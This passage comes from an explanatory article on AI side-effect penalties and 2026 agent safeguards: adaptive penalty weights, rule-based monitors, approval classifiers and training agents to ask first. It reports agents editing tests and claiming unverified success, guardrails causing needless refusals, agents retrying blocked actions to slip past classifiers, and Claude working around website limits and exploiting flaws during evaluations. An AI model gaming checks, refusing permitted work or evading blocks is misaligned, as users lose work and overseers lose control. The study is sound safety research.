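$$\sum_{(g,i)} w(g,i)\,\cdot\,\mathbf{1}\big[\text{agent } i \text{ can no longer reach } g\big]$$

where $w(g,i)$ is the importance of goal $g$ to agent $i$, and the bracket counts as 1 if the plan has put the goal out of reach and 0 otherwise. Extra steps cost the agent nothing in this calculation. Its task is certain to get done if any plan can do it, but nothing limits the delay, as slack would.

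In one test, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain, but neither can cross oil. The truck can clean up to three squares. An ordinary plan changed 17 facts about the world and blocked all three goals. A plan that minimised the number of changes made 13 and still blocked all three. The plan that accounted for the animals' goals blocked only one, but finding it took 38 seconds instead of half a second.

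Minimising change can even make matters worse. In a floor-tiling problem, it cut the number of changes from six to two but blocked another agent's goal, which the ordinary plan had left achievable. The ordinary planner blocked at least one goal in five of the twelve test problems. The goal-preserving planner did so only in the truck problem, where it could not keep all three goals achievable.

In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues applied the same idea to reinforcement learning in grid worlds. Both approaches need some knowledge of what others may want to do. Klassen and colleagues' planner also considers only what others can do once the agent has finished, and ignores any trouble the agent causes them along the way. The planner doesn't protect goals missing from its list, and the researchers warn that a robot might disrupt those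 goals further to preserve the listed ones.

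## Adjusting the penalty while the agent runs

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, describes a method that limits how often an agent may do harm, whereas slack limits how much task performance it may lose. The user chooses a target rate α, for example one harmful action in twenty. The agent's penalty weight λ rises after each harmful action and falls after each harmless one, so nobody has to find the right λ beforehand. The penalty is attainable utility preservation, adapted for agents built from language models.

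### Scores from weaker models

The original penalty compares Q-values. An agent can learn these in a small game, but nobody knows how to compute them for an agent that edits software. Overman and Bayati replace them with scores from several overseers, which can be anything that assigns a number to an action. In most of their experiments, they use language models weaker than the agent as overseers, hoping that several weak but trustworthy models can together restrain a stronger one.

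At each step the agent has a short list of possible actions, which always includes a baseline action $a_0$, such as doing nothing or leaving the decision to someone else. The agent gives each action $a$ in situation $s$ a usefulness score $U(s,a)$, and each overseer $i$ gives it a score $q_i(s,a)$. The penalty is

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\,\big|$$

and the agent takes the action with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda\,\Delta(s,a)$, choosing the baseline if there is a tie. The formula has no scaling term, because λ will adjust to whatever scale the overseers use.

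Suppose a character in a text game wants to get past a guard, and three overseers score each action from 0 to 10, with higher scores for better conduct.

| Action | Usefulness | Honesty | Harm avoidance | Trust | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait (baseline) | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Ask to pass | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Bribe the guard | 9 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| Return the guard's lost purse | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

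The agent offers a bribe when λ is below about 0.27, asks to pass when λ is between 0.27 and 2, and waits when λ is 2 or more. It never returns the purse, although that is as useful as asking and all three overseers prefer it. The penalty counts any difference from the baseline, including an improvement. Turner penalised gains because an agent that becomes more able may be taking power. That reason is weaker when a higher score means an overseer approves of the action.

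### Raising and lowering λ

After each action, the agent learns its loss $\ell_t$, a number from 0 for no harm to 1 for the worst harm. The new weight is

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where the step size η controls how fast λ moves. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a harmful action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful action, which is how the rule aims at one harm in twenty.

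Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues devised the rule in *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023) for decisions that rely on imperfect predictions. In one of their simulations, a robot crosses a busy area while a learned model predicts where the pedestrians will go. The rule adjusts how strongly the robot avoids pedestrians based on how close it has actually come to them.

The rule can limit harm only if some setting of λ stops it. Lekeufack and colleagues call this condition "eventually safe" and warn that such a setting does not always exist. Overman and Bayati prove that it exists for their penalty, under some assumptions. The baseline beats another action once λ reaches

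$$\frac{U(s,a) - U(s,a_0)}{\Delta(s,a)}$$

which is the action's extra usefulness divided by its penalty. If the situations and actions are finite in number, and every action except the baseline has a penalty above zero, one of these ratios is the largest. Call it $\bar\lambda$, or zero if no action is more useful than the baseline. At that weight or any higher one, the agent takes the baseline action in every situation. Overman and Bayati assume that the baseline never does harm, so harm stops there too.

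If every overseer gives a harmful action the same score as the baseline, the action's penalty is zero and no λ can stop it. If the scores differ only slightly, λ has to be large. The bribe is 7 points more useful than waiting and has a penalty of 13, so waiting scores higher once λ reaches 0.54. If the penalty were 0.1, λ would have to reach 70.

### The limit on average harm

The guarantee follows from adding up the changes in λ. After $n$ actions,

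$$\lambda_n = \lambda_0 + \eta\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\ell_t - \alpha n\Big)$$

which rearranges to

$$\text{average loss} = \alpha + \frac{\lambda_n - \lambda_0}{\eta n}$$

The weight cannot climb far above $\bar\lambda$. Once it is there, the agent does no harm and λ stops rising, and the last increase before that adds at most η. Replacing $\lambda_n$ with $\bar\lambda + \eta$ gives

$$\text{average loss} \le \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n}$$

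Suppose the threshold $\bar\lambda$ is 1, λ starts at 0, the step size is 0.1 and the agent takes 100 actions. The last term is then (10 + 1)/100, which makes the guarantee α + 0.11. With α = 0.05, the agent does harm in at most 16 of its first 100 actions. The allowance of 11 extra harms stays the same however long the run lasts, so after 10,000 actions the limit is 5.11%. The guarantee holds whatever situations the agent meets, even if an adversary chooses them.

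Most of the allowance is needed because the penalty starts at the lenient end. A designer who started at $\bar\lambda$ would need to allow for only one extra harm, but would have to know $\bar\lambda$. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed starting with a very strict penalty and relaxing it until the AI became useful. Overman and Bayati instead start their game-playing agent with no penalty, and λ rises when the agent causes its first harms.

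The theorem in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* proves only an upper limit, although the paper's lay summary describes the method as guaranteed to converge to the target. An agent that always takes a harmless baseline action also meets this limit.

### The same harm rate with and without useful work

The earlier small example of turning down the penalty shows how much the guarantee does not determine. In it, the agent chooses the useful plan at any λ between 0.05 and 0.3 if that plan has an impact of 2, and at no λ if its impact is 8. The table shows what happens over 100 steps if λ starts at 0 and α is 0.05.

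| Useful plan's impact | Step size η | Harmful steps | Useful steps | Idle steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 6 | 94 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 25 | 70 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 6 | 0 | 94 |

With a step size of 0.1, the agent does harm six times in each case. In one case it does useful work the rest of the time, and in the other it does nothing between harms. Automatic adjustment of λ can find a usable range if one exists, but cannot create one.

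The rule also doesn't keep λ in a usable range after finding one. In the first case, a fixed λ of 0.2 would produce 100 useful steps and no harm. With the rule, λ passes through 0.2 or settles below it, and it keeps falling after every harmless step until the agent chooses the harmful plan again. The rule can locate the lenient end of the range only by crossing it, so here the agent causes as much harm as α allows, though it could have avoided nearly all of it.

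If harm is rare enough, λ can fall below zero, and the agent then earns a bonus for departing from the baseline. Overman and Bayati prevent this in their code-repair experiment by keeping λ at or above zero.

The designer now also has to choose the step size. If it is small, the agent does more harm before λ becomes high enough. Lekeufack and colleagues' robot collided with people when the step size was close to zero. If the step size is large, a single harm raises λ far above the usable range, and the agent does nothing while λ comes back down.

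### Two text games

Overman and Bayati tested the method on *Hero of Kendrickstone* and *Pendragon Rising*, two interactive stories from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that tests whether agents behave ethically while pursuing a goal. The player chooses from about five actions at each step. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, scored how useful each action would be. Five calls to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 served as overseers for harm, honesty, other people's autonomy, fairness and trust.

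Separate calls to Sonnet counted each action's ethical violations in 13 categories, such as stealing and deception. The baseline was the action with the fewest violations, and the loss was the number of violations above that minimum, so the agent was not penalized for violations it could not avoid. This loss can exceed 1, the largest the theorem covers. Each setting had ten runs of 100 steps, with a step size of 0.1.

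| Setting | *Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline action only | 0% | 35.0 ± 8.1 | 0% | 250.0 ± 80.0 |
| α = 0.05 | 6.2 ± 1.0% | 39.5 ± 12.9 | 6.1 ± 1.0% | 316.2 ± 60.9 |
| α = 0.10 | 10.9 ± 2.7% | 49.0 ± 8.3 | 8.2 ± 1.1% | 332.2 ± 41.6 |
| α = 0.15 | 12.7 ± 3.4% | 55.5 ± 7.6 | 12.0 ± 3.6% | 343.3 ± 42.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5 ± 8.2% | 54.0 ± 7.3 | 30.0 ± 0.0% | 435.0 ± 0.0 |

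Violation rates were close to the targets, though slightly too high at α = 0.05, which Overman and Bayati attribute to the short runs. In *Kendrickstone*, the agent with α = 0.15 earned as much reward as the unrestrained agent and committed about 40% fewer violations, probably because good conduct is often rewarded in that story. In *Pendragon*, the agent with α = 0.10 earned only 76% of the unrestrained agent's reward.

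In another test, on 300 code-repair tasks, the agent solved 29.0% of the tasks without a penalty, and the rate of harmful patches was 55.0%. At α = 0.25 it solved 19.7%, with a harmful-patch rate of 21.0%, and at α = 0.05 it solved 14.3%, with a rate of 5.0%. With the baseline alone, it solved 12.0%.

### A grid world with seasons

A fixed λ can be too lenient at one time and too strict at another. To show this, Overman and Bayati built a 10-by-12 grid that an agent crosses to reach a goal. Eight species of wildlife live on the grid. They are common in summer and sparse in winter, and a year lasts 50 steps. The agent can see the wildlife but not the temperature. Entering an occupied square counts as harm, and the baseline action is to stay put.

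The overseers in this test are Q-values, one for each species, so both agents use essentially the original penalty and differ only in whether λ can change. Over five runs of 1,000 steps, an agent with λ fixed at 0.2 caused harm on 22.5% of steps and earned 62. An agent with an adjustable λ and α = 0.225 caused harm on 22.9% of steps and earned 70. Its harm rate varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points instead of 1.3.

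Overman and Bayati then started both agents from the same arrangement of wildlife in each season and watched them for 70 steps.

| Season | Agent | Harm | Longest wait | Squares visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Fixed λ | 88 | 24 steps | 34 |
| Summer | Adjusted λ | 61 | 14 steps | 24 |
| Winter | Fixed λ | 19 | 33 steps | 19 |
| Winter | Adjusted λ | 55 | 12 steps | 36 |

In winter, the agent with a fixed λ once waited 33 steps although there was little to harm. The adjusting agent moved more and did almost three times as much harm. Overman and Bayati call this the right trade-off because each square holds fewer animals in winter. But they define harm as the number of animals in the square, so the total of 55 should already reflect that. Someone who cared about the wildlife might prefer the agent that waited.

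This world was designed to bring out the advantage of adjusting λ, and the reward comparison uses only one fixed value. The example still shows that a single λ can be wrong in both seasons. It also shows that a constant target allows the agent the same rate of harm in winter as in summer, even though a lower rate would be easier to achieve in winter.

### A random filter would meet the target too

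An agent can meet its harm target even if its overseers cannot tell harmful actions from useful ones. The same rule can adjust the random filter described earlier, which accepts or blocks actions by chance, by raising its threshold after harm and lowering it otherwise. At a threshold of 1 the filter blocks everything, so harm stops. If the threshold starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, the guarantee after 100 steps is α + 0.11, as in the worked example. The proof relies on the feedback and on the strictest setting being harmless, but it assumes nothing about the quality of the scores.

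Statisticians have noticed the same thing about adaptive conformal inference, an earlier method that uses this kind of feedback to predict a set of possible answers instead of choosing an action. In *Beyond Conformal Predictors*, Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström (2024) note that its guarantee holds for "even completely random prediction sets", provided the method predicts every possible answer at one extreme and none at the other. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a still cruder method, which predicts the widest possible range 95% of the time and the narrowest the other 5%, so it is right about 95% of the time without using the data. The equivalent agent would take the baseline action 19 times out of 20 and a harmful action the other time.

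For this reason, Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, also compare methods by how narrow their predicted ranges are. The corresponding measure for an agent is how much useful work it does at a given rate of harm. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, account for usefulness in a similar way in their method for agents that use search and other tools. They observe that a rule that sends every case to a person "may be safe, but it is not useful". Their method first finds the settings that meet the harm limit, then chooses among them by weighing the remaining risk against the number of interruptions.

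### Comparison with a coin flip

A random filter can do no better than a weighted coin toss between the unrestrained agent and the baseline. If the overseers contribute anything, the method should earn more than such a coin toss at the same rate of violations. Overman and Bayati's 2025 paper, *Conformal Arbitrage*, makes this kind of comparison for a system that answers questions with a cheap model and refers doubtful ones to a better model. At equal cost, the system's accuracy ranged from 1.1 percentage points below that of choosing a model at random to 3.1 points above it. Their 2026 paper has no such comparison, but its figures allow a rough one.

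In *Kendrickstone* at α = 0.10, the violation rate was 10.9%, about 51% of the unrestrained agent's 21.5%. If the unrestrained agent played a randomly chosen 51% of games and the baseline agent played the rest, the average violation rate would also be 10.9%, and the average reward would be 35.0 + 0.51 × (54.0 − 35.0), or about 44.6. The table repeats this calculation for the other settings.

| Target α | *Kendrickstone*: coin flip | Reported | *Pendragon*: coin flip | Reported | Code tasks solved: coin flip | Reported |
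|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40.5 | 39.5 | 288 | 316 | 13.5% | 14.3% |
| 0.10 | 44.6 | 49.0 | 301 | 332 | 15.0% | 15.3% |
| 0.15 | 46.2 | 55.5 | 324 | 343 | 16.3% | 16.7% |

The method beats the coin flip in eight of the nine comparisons, so the overseers probably help, but most of the margins are small. At α = 0.10 in *Kendrickstone*, the lead is 4.4 and the spread between runs is 8.3. If that spread is a standard deviation, the average of ten runs is uncertain by about 2.6, and the coin flip's figure is uncertain too. The lead of 9.3 at α = 0.15 is harder to attribute to chance. On the code tasks, the lead at α = 0.05 is about two extra solutions in 300. The nine comparisons also share the same few results for the baseline and the unrestrained agent, so they are not independent.

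In the games, the baseline agent was also easy to beat because it chose at random among the actions tied for the fewest violations, ignoring how useful each one was. An agent that picked the most useful of them would also have no excess violations, and would probably earn more than 35.0 and 250. The experiment already had the information this agent needs, because finding the baseline required counting the violations of every available action. A fairer test would compare the unrestrained agent with this one.

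A larger lead requires better overseers, since λ only sets how much their scores count. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, found the same limitation in systems that interrupt a language-model agent when its estimated chance of failure passes a threshold. In simulated household tasks where that estimate was above 0.7, handing over to an expert was the best choice in 46% of cases and giving up was best in 48%. The estimates were similar in both kinds of case, so no threshold could separate them.

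Making the scores more accurate as probabilities didn't help, because the cases stayed in the same order. Training the system to predict how well an expert would do, instead of whether the agent would fail, cut the average shortfall relative to the best choice from 0.51 to 0.09. Similarly, an overseer that can tell harmful departures from helpful ones does more to permit useful action than any adjustment to λ.

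### Unseen harm, unsafe baselines and rare catastrophes

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their main theorem requires the agent to learn its exact loss after every action, but they extend it to late reports. If a report of harm can take up to $D$ steps to arrive, the limit on average loss over $n$ actions rises by $D/n$. A delay of 50 steps therefore adds 0.5 to the limit over 100 actions but only 0.005 over 10,000. Random errors in the reported losses also matter less over time if they average out to zero.

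Undetected harm is more serious. If a monitor misses half of all harmful actions at random, the rule keeps the reported rate near 5% while the true rate is near 10%, however long the agent runs. Opoku and Banahene give a reason to expect such misses in agents that work in several steps. A check on the final answer can pass even when the agent relied on a wrong document or a faulty tool.

The second requirement is a baseline action that does no harm. In their code experiment, Overman and Bayati tried four ways of choosing the baseline, and each gave a harm rate within about one percentage point of a 10% target. But all four had a harmless option to choose from. An agent driving a car on a winding road may not have one, and a rising λ would then push it towards a crash. Even their grid world doesn't strictly meet the requirement. Its harm formula counts the animals in the square where the agent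 ends its step, so staying put counts as harm if an animal is there.

Overman and Bayati also say the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The rule raises λ only after harm has happened, which is too late if the first harm is irreversible. A very low target doesn't solve this, because at α = 0.001 an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day may still do harm with ten of them. Since the largest possible loss is 1, one of those ten could be a disaster without breaking the guarantee. They recommend separate monitoring of individual actions for such risks.

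*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) targets rare, severe harm more directly than earlier work. Its method gives an agent a risk budget and puts extra weight on the worst outcomes. In tests with four language models under attack, a larger budget allowed more of the harmless steps and made the agents more useful, but it also allowed more of the dangerous steps.

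## Guardrails on language-model agents in 2026

Language-model agents now work with real files, accounts and websites, so researchers can count how often a safeguard stops harm and how often it stops useful work. Few of these safeguards are formal impact measures. Most are written rules, classifiers that approve or block each action, or extra training for the agent. Their results show the practical consequences of false positives and false negatives, but not whether a particular formula, such as attainable utility preservation, would work on these agents.

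### Rules learned from failed runs

*AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) describes a system that writes rules for coding agents from records of past failures. The system started with 461 runs in which an agent had done something wrong, such as editing unrelated files or claiming success without evidence. It turned each failure into a rule that states when the rule applies, what the agent must not do, any exceptions, and what to do instead. Merging overlapping rules left 15 guardrails.

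Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug that a test has exposed, and the agent changes the test so that it passes. A rule written in response forbids this unless the user asked for the test to be corrected, and requires the agent to fix the program and run the test again. A flat ban on editing tests would be simpler, but it would block legitimate work. The guardrails are instructions that the agent reads when they are relevant, and it can still ignore them.

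Dai and Wang tested the guardrails on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent attempted each of 100 new tasks three times with the guardrails and three times without them. Each task combined ordinary work with one trap, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction.

| Share of 300 runs | Without guardrails | With guardrails |
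|---|---|---|
| Agent did something abnormal | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Agent handled the trap correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| Agent finished all the legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Agent needlessly refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| Agent succeeded in every respect | 21.7% | 35.0% |

With the guardrails, abnormal runs fell by 61%, while the share of runs that finished their work fell from 49% to 42%, a difference that could be chance. Cancelling enough runs at random to get the same reduction in abnormal runs would have cut finished work to about 19% of runs, so the guardrails clearly separate harmful actions from useful ones to some extent. But they also introduced needless refusals in almost one run in five.

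Three reviewers then judged what the guardrails had changed in each of the 300 runs. They found a safety gain in 129 runs, no effect in 139 and an adverse effect in 32. Of those 32 runs, 25 lost legitimate work, 6 contained a new abnormal action and 1 had both problems. The adverse-effect count understates the loss of legitimate work, which also occurred in 29 of the 129 runs with a safety gain, for a total of 55 runs. Dai and Wang think the main remaining problem is that an agent often abandons the rest of its task once a guardrail applies, although it could safely continue.

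The reviewers could see which runs had guardrails, which may have influenced their judgements. Every task also contained a trap, so the experiment doesn't show how much useful work the guardrails would block on ordinary tasks, where they would have less harm to prevent.

### Blocking an action and letting the agent try again

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that sits outside the agent. FORGE records every message, action and result, and which earlier events could have influenced each one. Before an action runs, FORGE checks it against rules written in Datalog, a logical language for querying databases. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both a secret file and a document from an untrusted source, but allows it if it depends on only one of them. FORGE enforces such rules whatever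 the agent intends, provided that every relevant action passes through it and that it records events correctly, but it can't correct a badly written rule.

In one test, several agents searched a US government database of drug labels to judge whether a type of drug was linked to a health problem. The rules required each agent to get a supervisor's approval before searching in each new session. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised searches in 15 trials. When FORGE was used, it blocked 40 attempts with an explanation, and the agents then obtained approval and tried again. They reached the right answer in all 15 trials either way. With FORGE, the average trial took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4 and cost 7.1 cents instead of 5.9, which is about 3 seconds and half a cent more per block.

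A refusal would have been far more damaging. Every trial without FORGE broke the rule, so a safeguard that ended the task at the first violation would probably have lost all 15 answers. In general, a refusal loses the whole value of the task, while a block with a permitted way forward loses only the effort of taking it. Suppose a task is worth 100, asking permission reduces that value by 1, and a rule wrongly stops one task in five. If the agent gives up when stopped, the average loss is 20 per task. If it asks and continues, the average loss is 0.2. The rule is equally strict in both cases, but its designer can tolerate many more false positives if the agent can ask and continue.

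This works only if the supervisor rejects harmful actions. A supervisor who approves everything only delays them by three seconds. In this test, the supervisor was apparently willing to allow the searches, so the blocks enforced a procedure but may not have prevented any damage.

Blocking an action can even help an agent complete its task. In simulated customer service for an airline, FORGE stopped agents from breaking the airline's rules, such as the one against adding bags the customer hadn't asked for. The average success rate across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. In the 33 combinations of task and model where FORGE blocked something, the success rate rose by 31 percentage points. Breaking a rule often meant failing the task, and the agent learned of its mistake from the block while it could still correct it.

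Palumbo and colleagues found that the choice of rule matters a great deal. They compared two rules on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. The strict rule forbids any consequential action once untrusted material has entered the agent's context. The more detailed rule checks whether the user asked for the action and whether its target, such as the recipient of a payment, came from an acceptable source. All the agents in the table also received repeated reminders of the user's request. The last column gives the share of tasks completed when a weighted coin toss chooses between the unrestrained agent and an idle one, with the weight set to let through the same share of attacks.

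| Safeguard | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Coin toss: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders only | 83.7% | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Short list of permitted tools | 73.4% | 3.1% | 18% |
| Strict rule | 33.2% | 0.6% | 4% |
| Detailed rule | 62.5% | 0.9% | 5% |

All three safeguards do far better than a coin toss. The detailed rule permits almost twice as much useful work as the strict one, with a similar rate of successful attacks. The benchmark counts some attacks as successful even when FORGE stopped them from taking effect. Excluding those, the rates of successful attacks are 0.2% for the detailed rule and 0.3% for the strict one. The detailed rule does better because it uses more information about each action, but it still lost 21 percentage points of useful work compared with reminders alone.

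### Training an agent to ask first

A third approach is to train the agent itself. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, trained small language models to recognise which actions they could not take back. They labelled each tool by whether it only calculates, reads information, makes a correctable change, or makes an irreversible one. Sending an email belongs in the last group, because the recipient may already have read it. This group resembles the irreversible side effects that relative reachability penalises, except that people label each tool in advance.

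A program replays an agent's actions and uses the labels to check whether the agent asked the user before every irreversible one. Kovalenko and Redchych generated almost 3,000 office tasks, each with a correct solution, then trained the models on those solutions and on public examples of tool use.

On 498 new tasks of the same kinds, with familiar tools, Qwen3-4B originally succeeded 53% of the time and took 94 irreversible actions without asking. After training, it succeeded 99% of the time and took none. Training also reduced needless caution. When the user asked it to cancel an event and said there was no need to ask, the original model succeeded in 32% of cases and the trained model in all of them.

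The results were different in an online shop, where all the tools were new to it. The table compares several versions of Qwen3-4B on 547 shop tasks.

| Version | Tasks completed | Purchases, cancellations and refunds without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.4% | 7 |
| Trained on correct solutions | 82.6% | 24 |
| Same, with effects described and some tools renamed | 83.9% | 19 |
| Same as the second, with examples of declining when no tool fits | 73.9% | 64 |
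| Second version, trained further to prefer correct actions to faulty ones | 67.1% | 5 |

The trained model got more done than the original but took over three times as many irreversible actions without asking. It had apparently learned to ask before using particular office tools rather than before irreversible actions in general. Describing each tool's effect helped only a little. The last version was the most careful and completed the fewest tasks, which is the usual result of a stricter setting. But examples of declining made the model less careful and also reduced the number of tasks it completed. They taught it to decide whether a tool fitted the request, and it then seemed to use suitable tools without asking first.

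No version learned to ask which person the user meant when two contacts shared a first name. All of them, including the original, failed every such task, and one invited the wrong person to a meeting in 22 of 45 cases. The training had never rewarded this kind of question. Further training against specific mistakes, including acting on a guess, didn't help.

Refusals were easier to teach, even by accident. Some of the public examples contained phrases such as "I don't have access to tools", and a model trained on them failed to use a tool for 374 of 400 simple requests that needed one. In most of those cases it denied having a tool it had been given. It still scored 99% on the office tasks, so a developer who tested only familiar tasks would have missed the problem. Removing the refusals from the examples fixed this but made the model too willing to act. When given only unsuitable tools,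 it correctly declined 75% of the time, down from 89% before any training.

### Error rates of classifiers that approve actions

By default, Claude Code asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a replacement in which a language-model classifier approves or blocks each risky action. The classifier's fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first flagged.

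| Classifier | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions allowed (52 real cases) | Invented data leaks allowed (1,000 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false positives, but the classifier then misses two to three times as many dangerous actions. The 17% figure represents only about nine cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

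In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes to a program) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic also tried a classifier that was given the agent's actions but not the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions the user had plainly requested. A value-agnostic impact measure would have the same problem, since it also has no information about what the user wants.

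Anthropic's written instructions to the classifier are strict about side effects. Anything the agent decides to do by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and more than twenty default rules block actions such as mass deletion and switching off logs. To limit over-caution, the instructions make exceptions for routine steps, such as installing software that the project already lists as necessary. Edits inside the project folder skip the classifier altogether, because the user can review them and easily undo mistakes with version control, which keeps earlier copies.

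Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes later improvements, several of which give the classifier more information. For example, when a command could discard unsaved work, the classifier is now given information about whether any unsaved work exists. Anthropic also made one category stricter, so that the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user requests it.

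Human approval can miss dangerous actions that a classifier would block, because people often approve actions without reading them. Claude Code's users accept 97% of requests. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work through a coding session in which one request contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in the session and 5% after fifty or more requests. The experiment measured only how often dangerous commands were missed, so it doesn't show whether the people or the classifier would have blocked more harmless ones.

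The classifier did much worse in a harder test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment with deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which authorised actions closely resembled unauthorised ones. Auto mode blocked 27 of 142 unauthorised actions (19%) and 22 of 111 legitimate ones (20%), so it did no better than a random filter. Counting only the kinds of action that the classifier checks, it blocked about 30% of unauthorised actions and 32% of legitimate ones. These tasks were much harder than everyday work, so the 81% of unauthorised actions that auto mode allowed doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%.

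### When an agent works around a block

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer way to continue. If each block ended the session instead, even a low rate of false positives would stop many long tasks. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions at random, for example, about 55% of 200-action tasks would fail. At the first stage's rate of 8.5%, almost none would finish.

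But a second chance also helps a harmful action get through. If an agent tries three versions of a dangerous action, and the classifier has an independent 17% chance of missing each one, at least one version gets through about 43% of the time. Auto mode therefore tells a blocked agent to find a safer approach and not to evade the restriction. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it returns control to the user. These limits help, but the method still depends on the agent complying with a block.

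Anthropic found in October 2026 that its own models sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Its report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended, most of which involved such a workaround. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the model also submitted real forms, and *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) adds that it exploited basic software flaws to run commands. Anthropic considered these incidents less serious than some earlier ones, but it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

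Blocking live web access during evaluations is a filter at nearly its strictest setting. It prevents the agent being tested from harming real websites, but it also blocks all the harmless browsing those evaluations used to include. Anthropic can still test agents on copies of websites, though copies may lack the odd forms, broken pages and unexpected restrictions that led to the incidents. According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic said that its alignment training was not yet sufficient for searching the web and using a computer, the skills that live tests show best. The report also says that access will stay off until Anthropic is confident it can control its agents, but without live tests it will have less evidence for judging when that is. If customers keep using agents on the live web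 in the meantime, some faults may first appear in their work.
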